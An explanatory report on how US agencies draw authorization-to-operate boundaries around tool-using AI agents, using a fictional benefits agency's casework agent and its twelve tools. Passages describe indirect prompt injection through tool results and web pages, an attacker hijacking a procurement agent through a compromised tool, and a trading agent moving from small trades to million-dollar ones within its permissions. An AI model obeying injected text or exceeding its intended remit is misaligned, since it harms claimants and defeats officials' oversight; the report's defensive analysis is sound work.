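# Drawing authorization boundaries around tool-using AI agents

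## What an authorization to operate covers and what an AI agent consists of

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior US federal agency official's decision to let an information system run and to accept the risk that remains despite its safeguards. Federal systems need one before they go into service. The decision applies to a stated set of components, and the authorization boundary is the line around that set.

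Agencies now want to run AI agents under the same regime. An agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function or service, such as a database query or a web fetch. A conventional program calls the services its developers wrote into it, in sequences they could in principle map in advance. An agent chooses each tool while it runs, based on earlier results, so the official has a harder time knowing what the authorization covers.

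A fictional federal agency that pays benefits wants an AI agent to help its caseworkers look up files, check whether applications are complete and write to claimants, tasks that take up much of their day. Someone has to authorize the agent before it works on real cases.

### Who accepts the risk, and on what evidence

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each agency to run an agency-wide information security program. The duty to authorize individual systems comes from Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued the circular under FISMA and several other statutes. The circular requires agencies to name senior officials who authorize systems and to complete an initial authorization for each system before it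 becomes operational. It is not mandatory for national security systems, which follow their own rules.

The text dates from July 2016, years before language models could call tools, and OMB's *Circulars* page lists no later version. But it defines an information system broadly, as a discrete set of information resources organized for purposes such as collecting, processing or sharing information, and an agent fits that definition as written. The benefits agency can treat its agent as a new system with its own ATO or as an addition to a system it has already authorized. In either case, an official has to accept the risk.

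That person is the authorizing official. OMB reserves the role for a senior federal official or executive, so a contractor who builds the system cannot also accept its risk on the government's behalf. The official accepts risk to the agency's operations and property, and also to individuals, other organizations and the country. If the casework agent sends one claimant's medical history to another, the harm to the claimant is part of the risk the official accepted. The agency head remains accountable above the authorizing official. Because the system handles personal information, the senior agency official for privacy must approve the privacy plan and review the file before the authorizing official decides.

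The file is the authorization package, and the official depends on it heavily, since few people at that level will have tested the system themselves. Four documents matter most for an agent:

- The security plan sets out the system's security requirements and describes the safeguards that meet them or will meet them.
- The assessment report records what assessors found when they tested those safeguards.
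- The plan of action and milestones (POA&M) lists open weaknesses that the agency intends to fix. Weaknesses whose risk the agency has decided to accept do not belong on it.
- The data-flow diagram shows which components exchange data and where data cross the boundary.

OMB's minimum list contains the first three, along with a privacy plan and a privacy assessment. It omits the diagram, which usually comes with the security plan. The diagram deserves more attention for an agent than that omission suggests, because most of the difficulty lies in where data can go.

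The first authorization is based on a complete assessment of every safeguard in the plans, which OMB calls a zero-base review. Later decisions can follow at agreed intervals or after particular events. A continuous ATO builds on that option and stays in force based on current evidence.

### The boundary, the controls and the seven steps

OMB defines the authorization boundary as all the components that an authorizing official is asked to approve as one information system, excluding "separately authorized systems to which the information system is connected." The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards that agencies apply under OMB's circular. In its glossary, NIST treats *system boundary* as a synonym for authorization boundary and uses OMB's wording to define it.

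The definition leaves much open. In a footnote, OMB grants agencies "significant flexibility in determining what constitutes an information system" and where its boundary runs. Two agencies could buy the same agent and draw different boundaries around it, both within the rules. Wherever the boundary runs, the package must describe the components inside it, and assessors must test their safeguards. For a connected system outside the boundary, another official has accepted the risk, and the authorizing official approves the connection. The benefits agency might treat its payment system this way if that system already has an ATO.

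A public web page fits neither description well, because it is not a component of the agency's system and no federal official has authorized the server that hosts it. The definition excludes connected systems because they are separately authorized, so it offers the agency little guidance on one that nobody has authorized. This problem also arises with conventional systems, but it is constant for an agent that reads the open web.

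The system inside the boundary is protected by controls, which are required safeguards, usually taken from the catalogue that NIST publishes as Special Publication 800-53. Control AC-4, information flow enforcement, for instance, requires the system to enforce approved rules about where information may travel, both within the system and between it and connected systems. For the casework agent, one such rule might let data from a case file go into a letter to the claimant but block the same data from going into a web request. The catalogue states the requirement in general terms, so the agency has to decide what it means for this system, build something that enforces it and have an assessor check that it works.

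NIST arranges this work in seven steps, the Risk Management Framework. In NIST's order, with the benefits agency as the case, they run as follows:

1. Prepare. The agency gets ready to manage security and privacy risk, which includes settling who holds which role and how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Categorize. The agency rates the system and its information by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. OMB expects a moderate or high rating for confidentiality in most systems that hold personal information, so the casework agent will hardly qualify as low.
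3. Select. The agency picks controls from the catalogue, starting from the minimum set, or baseline, for that rating and adjusting it to the risks of the system. Some of them it can inherit, which means relying on a safeguard that another authorized system or provider maintains.
4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place and document how they did it.
5. Assess. Assessors determine whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired result.
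6. Authorize. The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and decides.
7. Monitor. The agency keeps watching the controls and the risks for as long as the system runs.

OMB's circular has agencies identify the boundary early in this sequence, alongside categorization and before they select controls. A component that the agency leaves out at that point gets no controls of its own in the third step and no test in the fifth, and the official may sign the authorization in the sixth without knowing about it.

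NIST is also working on overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system, for agents that work alone and for groups of agents. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), federal documents say "Super Intelligence" (SI) for AI. NIST's overlay project became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October, while NIST left its earlier publications unchanged. But Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies still write AI. The new abbreviation can also confuse readers of security plans, because the prefix SI has long meant "system and information integrity" in the control catalogue. The control SI-4, for example, is about monitoring a system and has no special connection with AI. Federal documents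 also call the Defense Department the Department of War, a separate change that came before the order.

### FedRAMP certifies, agencies authorize

The benefits agency does not own its agent's model. It sends text to a commercial provider, which runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. The government examines cloud services like this through a shared programme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), so that each agency does not have to start its own review from scratch.

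FedRAMP certifies a cloud service. An agency then uses the service as a third-party resource within a federal information system, and the agency's own official authorizes that system. For years people called FedRAMP's part a "FedRAMP authorization," and many mistook it for an acceptance of risk on behalf of the entire government. In *What's Changing in 2026*, which explains rules that took effect on 4 July 2026, the programme replaces the phrase with "FedRAMP Certification," partly to stop people confusing it with an agency's ATO under Circular A-130.

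The grades for cloud services changed for the same reason. They used to be low, moderate and high, which are also the ratings agencies must give their own systems. They are now certification classes from A to D. The benefits agency still has to rate its casework system itself and cannot copy the rating from the provider's certificate.

The provider's paperwork has also moved away from the agency's. Instead of a system security plan, FedRAMP now asks providers for a package overview and a "security decision record," which the agency uses in its own risk assessment. FedRAMP has also replaced the provider's POA&M with a list of accepted weaknesses, arguing that providers mostly used the POA&M to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway. The new label is franker, but an authorizing official who reads the list like the agency's own POA&M, which covers weaknesses the agency intends to repair,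 will expect fixes that the provider hasn't promised.

Both sets of terms will be in use for a while, because enforcement of the new rules begins on 1 January 2027 and existing certifications under the older process, known as Rev5, stay active until at least the end of 2028.

The FedRAMP certificate for the casework agent's hosted model covers some facts about the provider but nothing about the agency's use of the model, such as which case files the agency will send or which tools it has let the model use. The certificate also doesn't by itself make the model service one of the "separately authorized systems" in OMB's definition, because a certification is not an authorization.

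### The casework agent and its twelve tools

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the fullest official description of what an agent consists of. Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote it together in May 2026, including two from the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. It describes an agent built on a language model as containing the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It also lists the agent's permissions to act, which may be the most important item for an authorizing official.

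An agent also includes a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness passes text to the model and carries out or refuses the tool calls the model requests. The benefits agency runs its own harness and connects it to the hosted model and twelve tools.

| Tools | Number | Use in casework | Who runs the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal read interfaces | 6 | Look up case records, stored documents, payment history, eligibility rules, appointments and addresses | The agency |
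| Internal write interfaces | 2 | Change the case record; issue outgoing letters | The agency |
| Web fetcher | 1 | Retrieve public web pages, such as a clinic's contact details | Whoever runs the website |
| Code sandbox | 1 | Run short programs that the model writes, for example to recompute a payment | The agency |
| Translation server | 1 | Translate letters for claimants | An outside company |
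| Sub-agent launcher | 1 | Start another agent on part of a task | The agency |

Most of the items on the list are already on a human caseworker's desktop computer, but only eight of the twelve tools are plain interfaces to the agency's own records and letters. Of the other four, two send data to parties outside the agency, one runs code that did not exist when the official signed the authorization, and one creates further agents.

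The agency would also go beyond the advice of the six agencies, which recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. Benefits files are sensitive, and a wrong entry in a case record can stop someone's income. This guidance does not forbid the project, but an authorizing official who approves it should know that two of the government's own security agencies advise more caution, and should be able to give reasons for departing from their advice.

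The guidance supports the benefits agency's approach on one point. It advises organisations to handle the security of agents within their established cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline, because AI systems run on software, hardware and networks like any other IT. That is a reasonable case for putting agents through the ATO process, though it leaves open how well the process works for them.

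### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a caseworker asks the agent whether a claimant's application is complete. The first tool call goes like this:

1. The caseworker types the question. The harness combines it with the developers' standing instructions and with a description of each tool, which gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it expects.
2. The harness sends all of this to the hosted model. The text that the model can take into account at one time is its context window, which has a fixed maximum size. The model can make no use of a case file unless the harness has put the contents there.
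3. The model returns text. This time the text is a structured request, which names the document-store tool and gives the case number as its input. So far nothing has happened in the agency's systems.
4. The harness reads the request and applies whatever rules the developers gave it. It may refuse, in which case it sends the model an error message. If it agrees, it calls the document store with a credential that the agency issued for the purpose.
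5. The document store returns a list of the papers on file.
6. The harness adds the list to the earlier text and sends the whole to the model again. The model now produces either another tool request or an answer, which the harness shows to the caseworker.

Two features of this loop matter for a boundary. The first is that the third and fourth steps are split between the model, which produces requests, and the harness, which can act on them. Any rule that has to hold whatever the model produces must therefore be enforced in the harness, the credential or the tool itself. An instruction in the context window telling the model to leave payment records alone may well work most of the time, but it does not block a request if the model makes one anyway.

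The second is how often data leave the agency. In the simplest design, the harness resends the full text with each request to the model. A task with *n* sequential tool calls takes *n* + 1 requests, and the result of the first call goes to the provider *n* times. If the casework agent makes five calls before it answers, the list of the claimant's papers goes to the provider five times. Some services store the conversation so that the harness sends only what is new, which reduces traffic but leaves the claimant's data with the provider between requests. A data-flow diagram with a single arrow from "agent" to "document store" would show neither arrangement, because it omits the provider.

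Tool results also affect an agent more than they affect most software, because they enter the context window next to the developers' instructions and can influence the next request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that two-way integration lets tools send potentially arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that web search can bring in text that an attacker has planted. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Even a list of papers from the agency's own document store could carry such text, because claimants wrote many of the papers.

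The translation tool brings an outside company into the loop. The harness reaches the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, and it can run on the agency's own machines or, as here, on someone else's. When the harness connects, it requests a list of the server's tools and passes their names, descriptions and expected inputs to the model. A translation request then follows the same six steps, except that the text of the letter goes to the outside company in the fourth. The company also wrote the tool description now in the agent's context window, so its text influences the model's choices even before anyone requests a translation.

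The launcher starts a sub-agent, which is an agent that does part of another agent's task. The six agencies call this "spawning." If the caseworker asks for a review of forty old files, the model can request the launcher, and the harness then starts a second loop with its own instructions and context window. The sub-agent works through some of the files and returns a summary, which the first agent receives like any other tool result. The sub-agent may run for less than a minute. The tools and credentials that the harness gives it determine what it can reach, and a careless design passes on everything the first agent had, including the launcher.

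## Does a tool-using agent break the idea of a fixed boundary?

The casework agent can start a sub-agent that lasts less than a minute, and it can run a program that nobody had written when the official signed the authorization. A sceptic could conclude that the ATO process cannot work for agents at all. The argument would go like this:

1. An authorization covers the components and data flows that its package describes.
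2. An agent settles its components and data flows only while it runs.
3. Therefore the authorization does not cover what runs.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) come close to arguing that a tool-using agent breaks the idea of a fixed boundary. They write that nobody can specify the system's boundary at design time because an agent can discover other agents and work with them at runtime. Their subject is access control, where "authorization" means deciding whether a user or program may perform a given action on a given resource. An ATO, by contrast, is an official's acceptance of the risk of a whole system. Much of the research on agent authorization uses the word in the access-control sense. Its findings matter for an ATO because permissions are among the controls the official relies on. But evidence that fixed permissions suit agents badly does not by itself show that a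 fixed boundary suits them badly too.

### What NIST asks of a system that changes

The first premise makes an authorization sound like an inventory, in which anything missing on the day of signing falls outside. NIST took a looser view well before there were agents to worry about. Cloud computing and shared network services had already produced systems whose parts come and go, and NIST dealt with them in its *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010). It called such parts dynamic subsystems. They may join a system after it starts and leave before it ends, and an outside provider may run them. According to NIST, this generally leaves the outer boundary where it was, on four conditions:

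- The system's design includes the dynamic subsystems.
- The security plan contains the controls that they need.
- The plan also states constraints and assumptions about them, such as the functions they perform and the systems they connect to.
- The organization checks that they conform, as part of continuous monitoring. It can check by hand or automatically, before a subsystem connects or while it does so.

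As long as the subsystems conform, the organization can add and remove them without reassessing the entire system.

The benefits agency could treat its sub-agents this way. The security plan would describe a type of sub-agent by stating which tools it may hold, which records it may open, how long it may run and whether it may start others. Forty sub-agents that fit the description would all be instances of a type the official has approved. If one had a thirteenth tool, it would not fit the description and the authorization would not cover it. On this reading, the first premise is true but harmless, since a package can describe a kind of component and its limits without listing each instance.

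NIST replaced the 2010 guide in December 2018 and withdrew it a year later. The current version, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, has an appendix on boundaries for complex systems, but the appendix no longer includes the passage on dynamic subsystems. The old rule is still compatible with both the appendix and the main discussion of boundaries. Like OMB, NIST gives organizations flexibility over boundaries, though the elements inside should generally be under the same direct management, which means the same budgetary, programmatic or operational authority. Organizations can also consider whether the elements serve the same mission, handle similar information or run in a similar environment, and they revisit the scope periodically through continuous monitoring. An agency could therefore adopt the 2010 conditions as its own practice, but it would have to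 defend them on their merits and could not cite them as current guidance.

NIST did keep its advice on parts that an outside provider controls. Both versions list four complications in nearly the same words: the line between what the provider owns and what the organization owns may blur, the organization may have very little control over the provider, the service may change rapidly, and the organization may need to start using it very quickly. At least the limited control and the rapid change apply to the hosted model and the translation server. NIST concedes that in such cases the usual checks, such as design analysis and testing before deployment, may not be feasible. The organization may have to depend on its trust in the provider, or use the service only where it finds the risk of exchanging information acceptable. If it doesn't trust the provider enough, it can add compensating controls,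 accept more risk, find a more trustworthy provider or do without the service.

So the framework lets an official authorize a system with parts that change and parts that nobody on the government's side can fully test. That answers the first premise under the rules, but the evidence is less reassuring because the official may be accepting a risk that the assessors could not measure.

The 2010 conditions also fit an agent unevenly. NIST's examples of constraints cover both a subsystem's functions and its connections. Unlike a network filter, which performs the same function every day, a sub-agent does different things depending on the text it reads, so it would be hard to build an automatic check that it is only "reviewing files". Checking its connections is ordinary network engineering, and the reply to the second premise depends on such checks.

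### Counting sequences and counting destinations

Suppose a task takes 14 tool calls and the casework agent can pick any of its twelve tools for each call. There are 12¹⁴ possible sequences of tools, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵, and an assessor who tested one per second would need about 41 million years. Each call also carries an input, such as a case number or a web address, which multiplies the possibilities again.

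The sceptic is right that nobody can list these sequences, but authorization doesn't require such a list. A caseworker with the same twelve functions on a desktop computer could also use them in 1.3 × 10¹⁵ orders, and no authorizing official asks for a list of those. The official needs the package to show where data can go, and the number of possible destinations doesn't grow the way the number of sequences does.

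The reachable set of an agent is every system and data store it could touch under the limits enforced on it, whether or not it ever does. If R(t) stands for the places that tool t can reach, the reachable set R of an agent with twelve tools is

R = R(t₁) ∪ R(t₂) ∪ … ∪ R(t₁₂)

The formula does not include the length of the task. A longer task calls the same endpoints more often or in a different order. The eight internal interfaces contribute at most eight known endpoints. A task of 14 calls to those eight could follow about 4.4 × 10¹² different sequences, but all of them would use only endpoints that fit on a single page of the security plan.

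Ibrahim and Li answer their own objection in much the same way. They say listing every allowed operation is infeasible because agents can trigger such a wide range of actions, and they recommend limiting access to resources instead.

The formula applies only if no call adds a tool or extends what an existing tool can reach. It is useful only if someone can write down each R(t). The remaining four tools make both conditions hard to meet.

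| Tool | Reach without a limit | What would bound it |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetcher | Any public web server | A list of approved sites |
| Code sandbox | Whatever its network connection allows | No network connection and no credentials |
| Translation server | The company's server and anyone to whom the company passes the text | A fixed address for the first step; only a contract for the rest |
| Sub-agent launcher | Whatever the new agent's tools and credentials reach | A rule that a new agent gets no tool or access its parent lacks |

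The public web is finite, but it changes by the minute and no package could describe it. A list of approved sites would fix that, although the agent could then look up a clinic's contact details only if someone had approved that clinic's website. The translation server is a problem even with a limit, because the agency can enforce where the letter goes first but must rely on the company's account of where it goes next.

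An agent can also gain access to new resources in the middle of a task. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with accounts, credentials and entitlements that an outside provider creates for an agent while it works. If the code sandbox had a network connection, a program could register with a free file-conversion service and receive an access key, which would add a new member to the reachable set. The paper proposes a check, before the usual check on each action, to decide whether the acquired resource may enter the set at all. For the benefits agency, refusing all such resources would probably be enough. The harness would use only credentials that the agency issued, and the sandbox would have no route to a registration page.

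The second premise, then, holds for some agents and not others, depending on choices the agency makes when it designs the system. If the casework agent has an open web fetcher and a networked sandbox, its destinations aren't settled until it runs, and a package that claims to describe them is wrong. With the limits in the table, the agency knows before the first task which places the agent can contact directly, but not in what order.

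### Permitted calls that add up to harm

A short list of destinations does not make an agent safe. Suppose the casework agent has only its eight internal tools. It reads a medical report in one claimant's file, looks up a second claimant's address and issues a letter that sends the report to the second claimant. Every call goes to a known endpoint with a valid credential, and the package describes every component involved.

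The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar failure on a larger scale. In their scenario, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. *MI9* (2025), a proposal for governing agents while they run, describes a trading agent cleared for small retail trades that moves on to trades worth millions, all within its original permissions.

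These two examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because both organizations wrote their permissions too loosely, a common mistake with a known fix. A cap on trade size would have stopped the trading agent, and narrower access would have limited the damage from the procurement agent. The misdirected letter is harder to prevent, because caseworkers need an agent that can read files, find addresses and send letters. The agency should restrict most tasks to a single claimant's case, but a caseworker who wants forty old files reviewed together needs an agent that holds information from all forty.

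Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on this kind of problem. They separate whether an agent can reach an endpoint from whether a given call is permissible for the person, task and data involved. They answer the second question by tracking who passed authority to whom, and where information came from and where it can flow. They name "aggregation bounds" as one of the main gaps in existing mechanisms, meaning limits on what a series of calls may add up to when each call is acceptable alone. An agency will probably not find a finished product that closes this gap.

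The agency cannot review 10¹⁵ sequences, but it can review the flows between tools. Twelve tools make 144 ordered pairs of source and destination, counting flows from a tool back to itself. For each pair, the agency can decide whether the output of the first tool may go into a call to the second, and under what conditions. Control AC-4, information flow enforcement, requires this kind of rule anyway. The rule "A stored document may go into a letter only if both belong to the same claimant" would catch the misdirected medical report, provided the harness can track which claimant each piece of text came from. Reviewing pairs will miss harm that depends on quantity, such as ten thousand correct-looking changes to case records in an hour, and harm that needs three or more sources at once.

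The comparison with a caseworker helped against the second premise but is less helpful here. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that access control is not the only safeguard on human staff. An employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still hold back because it is inappropriate in the circumstances or needs a superior's approval. Organizations could tolerate broad permissions partly because of that restraint. An agent that takes over a caseworker's permissions does not automatically take on the professional obligations that made them tolerable. A model may well decline a strange request, but that is not an enforced limit. This is a reason for caution about Ibrahim and Li's suggestion that an employee's AI assistant could inherit the employee's access to documents, although they also want authority to narrow each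 time someone delegates it.

These problems are not unique to agents. In 2010, NIST warned that knowing the security of each subsystem does not necessarily give complete knowledge of the whole system's security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners now call component-level analysis insufficient for agents and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards that come from interactions between parts. A list of components never fully described what a system might do, but this mattered less for most software because developers had fixed most of the interactions in code that an assessor could read.

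### Existing frameworks or a new one

If the boundary still holds but the official learns less from it than before, agencies might need a different framework for agents. Two 2026 publications seem to disagree on this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, favour established security frameworks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for a risk management framework for agentic AI. They based their agenda on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts and on a workshop. The workshop participants ranked this framework tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness among the priorities they considered.

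The disagreement looks bigger than it is because three different things are called frameworks. NIST's Risk Management Framework governs the ATO. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is general guidance on the risks of AI and is not used to authorize systems. Gekker and colleagues propose a third, which they describe as a blueprint that organizations can adopt or adapt, and explicitly not as a new government compliance standard. It is meant to extend standards such as NIST's AI framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to fit into an organization's existing governance without duplicating controls. An agency could adopt all of it and still issue an ordinary ATO.

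Their framework also begins with a boundary that amounts to a reachable set, though it does not use that term. Organizations must define which systems and data an agent may access and enforce those limits by technical means, because a written policy alone is not enough.

The six agencies do not think existing frameworks are adequate as they stand. They call the relevant standards immature, warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents, and want new evaluation methods made for agents.

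Gekker and colleagues think current frameworks don't adequately cover systems that keep making decisions over many steps. They want a single set of standards for an agent's whole life, because they think standards work best when designed as a whole. Assessors would examine how an agent plans and picks tools as well as what it produces. New abilities, such as changing production systems, calling external interfaces or creating sub-agents, could trigger a formal review. The casework agent would have all three on its first day, so the trigger would add little to its initial ATO and would matter mainly when the agency changes the agent later.

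Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and evaluation of AI systems, and another co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that develops tools for overseeing agents. The authors disclose that their recommendations could expand the market for both companies, and RAND, where several of them work, had independent reviewers check for this kind of influence. These commercial interests are a reason to look closely at how much of what they recommend an agency needs, though the six agencies also see the gap they describe.

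The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether agents should check one another. For actions with moderate stakes, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents, with a human added when the stakes are high. Gekker and colleagues advise against using such checks as a main safeguard, because agents trained on similar data may share blind spots and fall for the same malicious input. If the benefits agency planned to have a second agent approve each outgoing letter, its authorizing official would have to decide whose advice to follow. Gekker and colleagues' objection is strongest if both agents run on the same hosted model. A rule in the harness that blocks any letter containing another claimant's case number would be cruder than a second agent, but it would not fail for the same reasons as the first agent.

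## Deciding which components belong inside the boundary

The benefits agency knows roughly how it will limit its agent's tools, but it still has to decide which parts of the agent its authorizing official will answer for. OMB and NIST leave most of that decision to the agency. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List every resource the agent uses, including those nobody would call a tool, such as the store that holds its standing instructions.
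2. For each resource, ask what data it handles and what it could affect if it failed or an attacker took control of it.
3. Place it inside or outside the boundary.
4. Record which data flow in and out of it, and the reason for the placement.

If an agency starts by drawing the diagram, it will include only the parts it already has in mind, and nobody will ask the second step's questions about the rest.

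An ordinary software inventory is a weak basis for the list because it records what is installed but little about what each item may do. It would show the casework agent's connection for reading documents much like its connection for changing case records, though only the second can stop someone's income. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory format that also records, for each agent, which data the tools can reach, how much the credentials allow, whether memory persists, which outside systems the agent can change, which actions need approval and what gets logged. The paper argues that many dangerous changes appear in an agent's configuration before they show up as incidents, so reviewers should have something to inspect before the agent goes live. The format records declared authority, so the agency still has to check that the harness enforces the declared limits.

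For the fourth step, the agency can use a checklist that FedRAMP (2021) wrote for cloud providers and has since replaced. Every tool, service or component that the security plan mentions should appear on the boundary diagram, along with every point where data enter or leave. The test environment belongs inside the boundary if it uses federal data, which matters for the benefits agency because its developers will be tempted to try new instructions for the agent on real case files.

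### FedRAMP's scope test

The second step needs a test for which resources matter, and the agency can borrow one from the cloud programme. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) tells cloud providers which of their resources must go through assessment. A resource is in scope if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is likely to handle federal customer data.
- It is likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the federal customer data that the service handles.

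The scope depends much on the definitions, which FedRAMP (2026) treats as part of the rules. "Handle" covers any action taken with information, including displaying or transmitting it, so a relay handles information even if it stores none. "Likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in the context, which is open to interpretation. An information resource can be a person or a policy as well as a machine. Federal customer data are whatever an agency or its users supply to the service, but not account information and telemetry that the provider generates itself. A caseworker's question to the hosted model is therefore federal customer data, but the provider's record of the response time is not. Such metadata can still come into scope under the second condition, for example if they would help an attacker get into the service.

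Cloud services often depend on other companies' services. When the test catches one of these third-party resources, the provider must document four facts about it:

- how the provider uses and configures it;
- why the provider uses it;
- what measures reduce its potential impact on federal customer data;
- what compensating controls do the same.

The rule doesn't define the difference between the last two. In ordinary NIST usage, a compensating control substitutes for a missing required safeguard. The provider must also document the information flows for every resource in the service.

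The rule takes effect in stages. Providers have been able to adopt it since 4 July 2026, and since then it has been mandatory for first certifications through 20x, FedRAMP's newer route, which relies mainly on measured outcomes. It becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027 for first certifications under Rev5, which relies mainly on documented plans. Existing certifications of both types must also comply from 1 January, but they have a grace period until their first independent assessment that starts after that date. These assessments are usually annual, so authorizing officials could still be reading certification packages with the older kind of scope for much of 2027.

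In a draft of the rule, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), FedRAMP gave two reasons for no longer using "authorization boundary" as its own term. An agency that authorizes a cloud service always includes some resources from its own environment, so its boundary never matches the provider's, and using one term for both confused people. FedRAMP also associated the term with traditional systems, where a physical or logical line was supposed to contain the flow of information. The draft told agencies to keep following OMB and NIST when they draw their own boundaries, so the benefits agency isn't required to apply the scope test to its agent. It can still use the test, with "case data" in place of "federal customer data."

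The draft was also stricter about third-party services that FedRAMP had not certified. Every aspect of such a service that met the test would have been in scope, whereas for a certified service only the provider's configuration and use of it would have been. The 2026 rule requires the same four facts in both cases.

The provider now decides what meets the test. Under the 2021 guidance, the authorizing official decided what belonged inside, in consultation with the provider. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services, reads the 2026 rules as letting the provider set the scope in return for openness about third parties. That reading seems right, and the change leaves an agency few ways to object. FedRAMP's (2026) May preview of the agency rules lets agencies ask questions about a certified service but bars them from adding security requirements unless the agency head or a delegate finds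 a demonstrable need. If the benefits agency thinks its model provider has set the scope too narrowly, its practical remedies are to send the model less data or choose another provider.

### Three places to put the line

The scope test identifies the resources that matter, but not which of them belong in the agent's own ATO. Suppose the systems behind the agent's eight internal interfaces, such as case management and the document store, already have their own ATOs. The agency could then draw the boundary around the agent and all its tools, around the agent's runtime alone, or around an existing system, with the agent added as a new component.

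If the agency draws the boundary around the agent and all its tools, one official sees the whole chain, from the caseworker's question to the letter in the post. But the agency must then assess every system behind the eight interfaces a second time, although other officials have already accepted the risk of those systems and other managers run them. The wide boundary also gives the false impression that everything the agent touches is inside it. The translation company and the public web stay outside the agency's control wherever it draws the boundary.

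One option is to draw the boundary around the runtime, which consists of the model, the harness and whatever they keep between calls, and to treat tools as outside connections. Surapani and colleagues come close to this placement, though in the context of access control, when they call agent tooling an "operational boundary" where a model's plan becomes an action that others can see. The argument for using it in an authorization to operate (ATO) appears in an unsigned post on trackr.live, which relies on reasoning and cites no cases or data. The post recommends treating every tool as an external system, even a database on the same private network, because whatever the tool returns can carry instructions into the context window. It would set the runtime's limits according to which tools the harness permits for a particular user in a particular session.

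This reasoning works only for systems that have their own ATOs. Nobody has separately authorized the code sandbox or the sub-agent launcher, so if the agency labels them as external connections, no official is responsible for them.

The main drawback of drawing the boundary at the runtime is paperwork, since each connection needs a description and usually an agreement with the connected system's owner. Harm that crosses several connections, such as the misdirected medical report, is also easy to miss. The official for the document store has approved only reading, and the official for the letter system has approved only sending, so the agent's own authorizing official has to look for harm that arises from the combination.

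**Around an existing system, with the agent as an added component.** The agency could amend the ATO of its case management system. This option takes the least work, because the official already knows the data and many of the controls are in place. But the existing package describes caseworkers who open files on a screen. Its diagram shows no hosted model that receives the contents of those files, and the agent could end up as one more line in a long list of components. The trackr.live post criticizes programs that attach a one-page "AI appendix" to an old package and hope the assessor accepts it, though it gives no figures.

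Adding the agent to an existing system makes sense if all the agent's tools belong to that system. The casework agent also reaches documents, payments and outgoing letters, so the case management system would gain connections unrelated to its original purpose. The runtime line is the better choice for this agent, provided the agency brings the sandbox and the launcher inside it.

None of the three boundaries covers a tool added after the official has signed. The trackr.live post points out that a tool registered through MCP can join a running agent without any change to the agent's code. The harness should therefore block any tool that isn't on the approved list, whichever boundary is chosen.

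### The casework agent, component by component

A boundary drawn at the runtime line divides most tools. The harness holds a small connector program and a credential for each tool, and both are inside the boundary. The system the connector connects to may be outside. The table shows the result of the scope test for each component and, for tools, gives the placement of that system.

| Component | Handles case data? | What it could affect | Placement |
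|---|---|---|---|
| Case record lookup | Yes | Privacy, if it returns more files than the task needs | Outside, has its own ATO |
| Document lookup | Yes | The agent's answers, through text that claimants wrote | Outside, has its own ATO |
| Payment history | Yes | Privacy of financial details | Outside, has its own ATO |
| Eligibility rules | No | Every judgment about whether an application is complete | Outside, has its own ATO |
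| Appointments | Yes | Whether claimants attend | Outside, has its own ATO |
| Addresses | Yes | Who receives a letter | Outside, has its own ATO |
| Case record update | Yes | A claimant's income | Outside, has its own ATO |
| Letter issue | Yes | Privacy, since letters leave the agency | Outside, has its own ATO |
| Web fetcher | Only if a request contains it | The agent's answers, through fetched text | Fetcher inside; websites outside, with no ATO |
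| Code sandbox | Yes | Payment calculations | Inside |
| Translation server | Yes, whole letters | Privacy, and what claimants are told | Outside, with no ATO; blocked for now |
| Sub-agent launcher | Yes | Whatever the new agent can reach | Inside |
| Hosted model | Yes, everything in the context window | Every tool request | Inside, with the provider's certification as evidence |
| Prompt store | It should not | Every task | Inside |
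| Agent's memory | Yes | Later tasks | Inside |
| Agent's logs | Yes | What investigators can find out after an incident | Inside |

All sixteen components pass the scope test, so the test excludes very little for an agent like this one. It would exclude an outside service that only checks whether the caseworkers' login page responds. The test is most useful for its second condition, which brings components into scope even if they hold no case data. A reviewer who looked only for personal data would skip the eligibility rules and the prompt store, which contain nothing about any claimant, but a wrong rule or an altered instruction could affect thousands of decisions.

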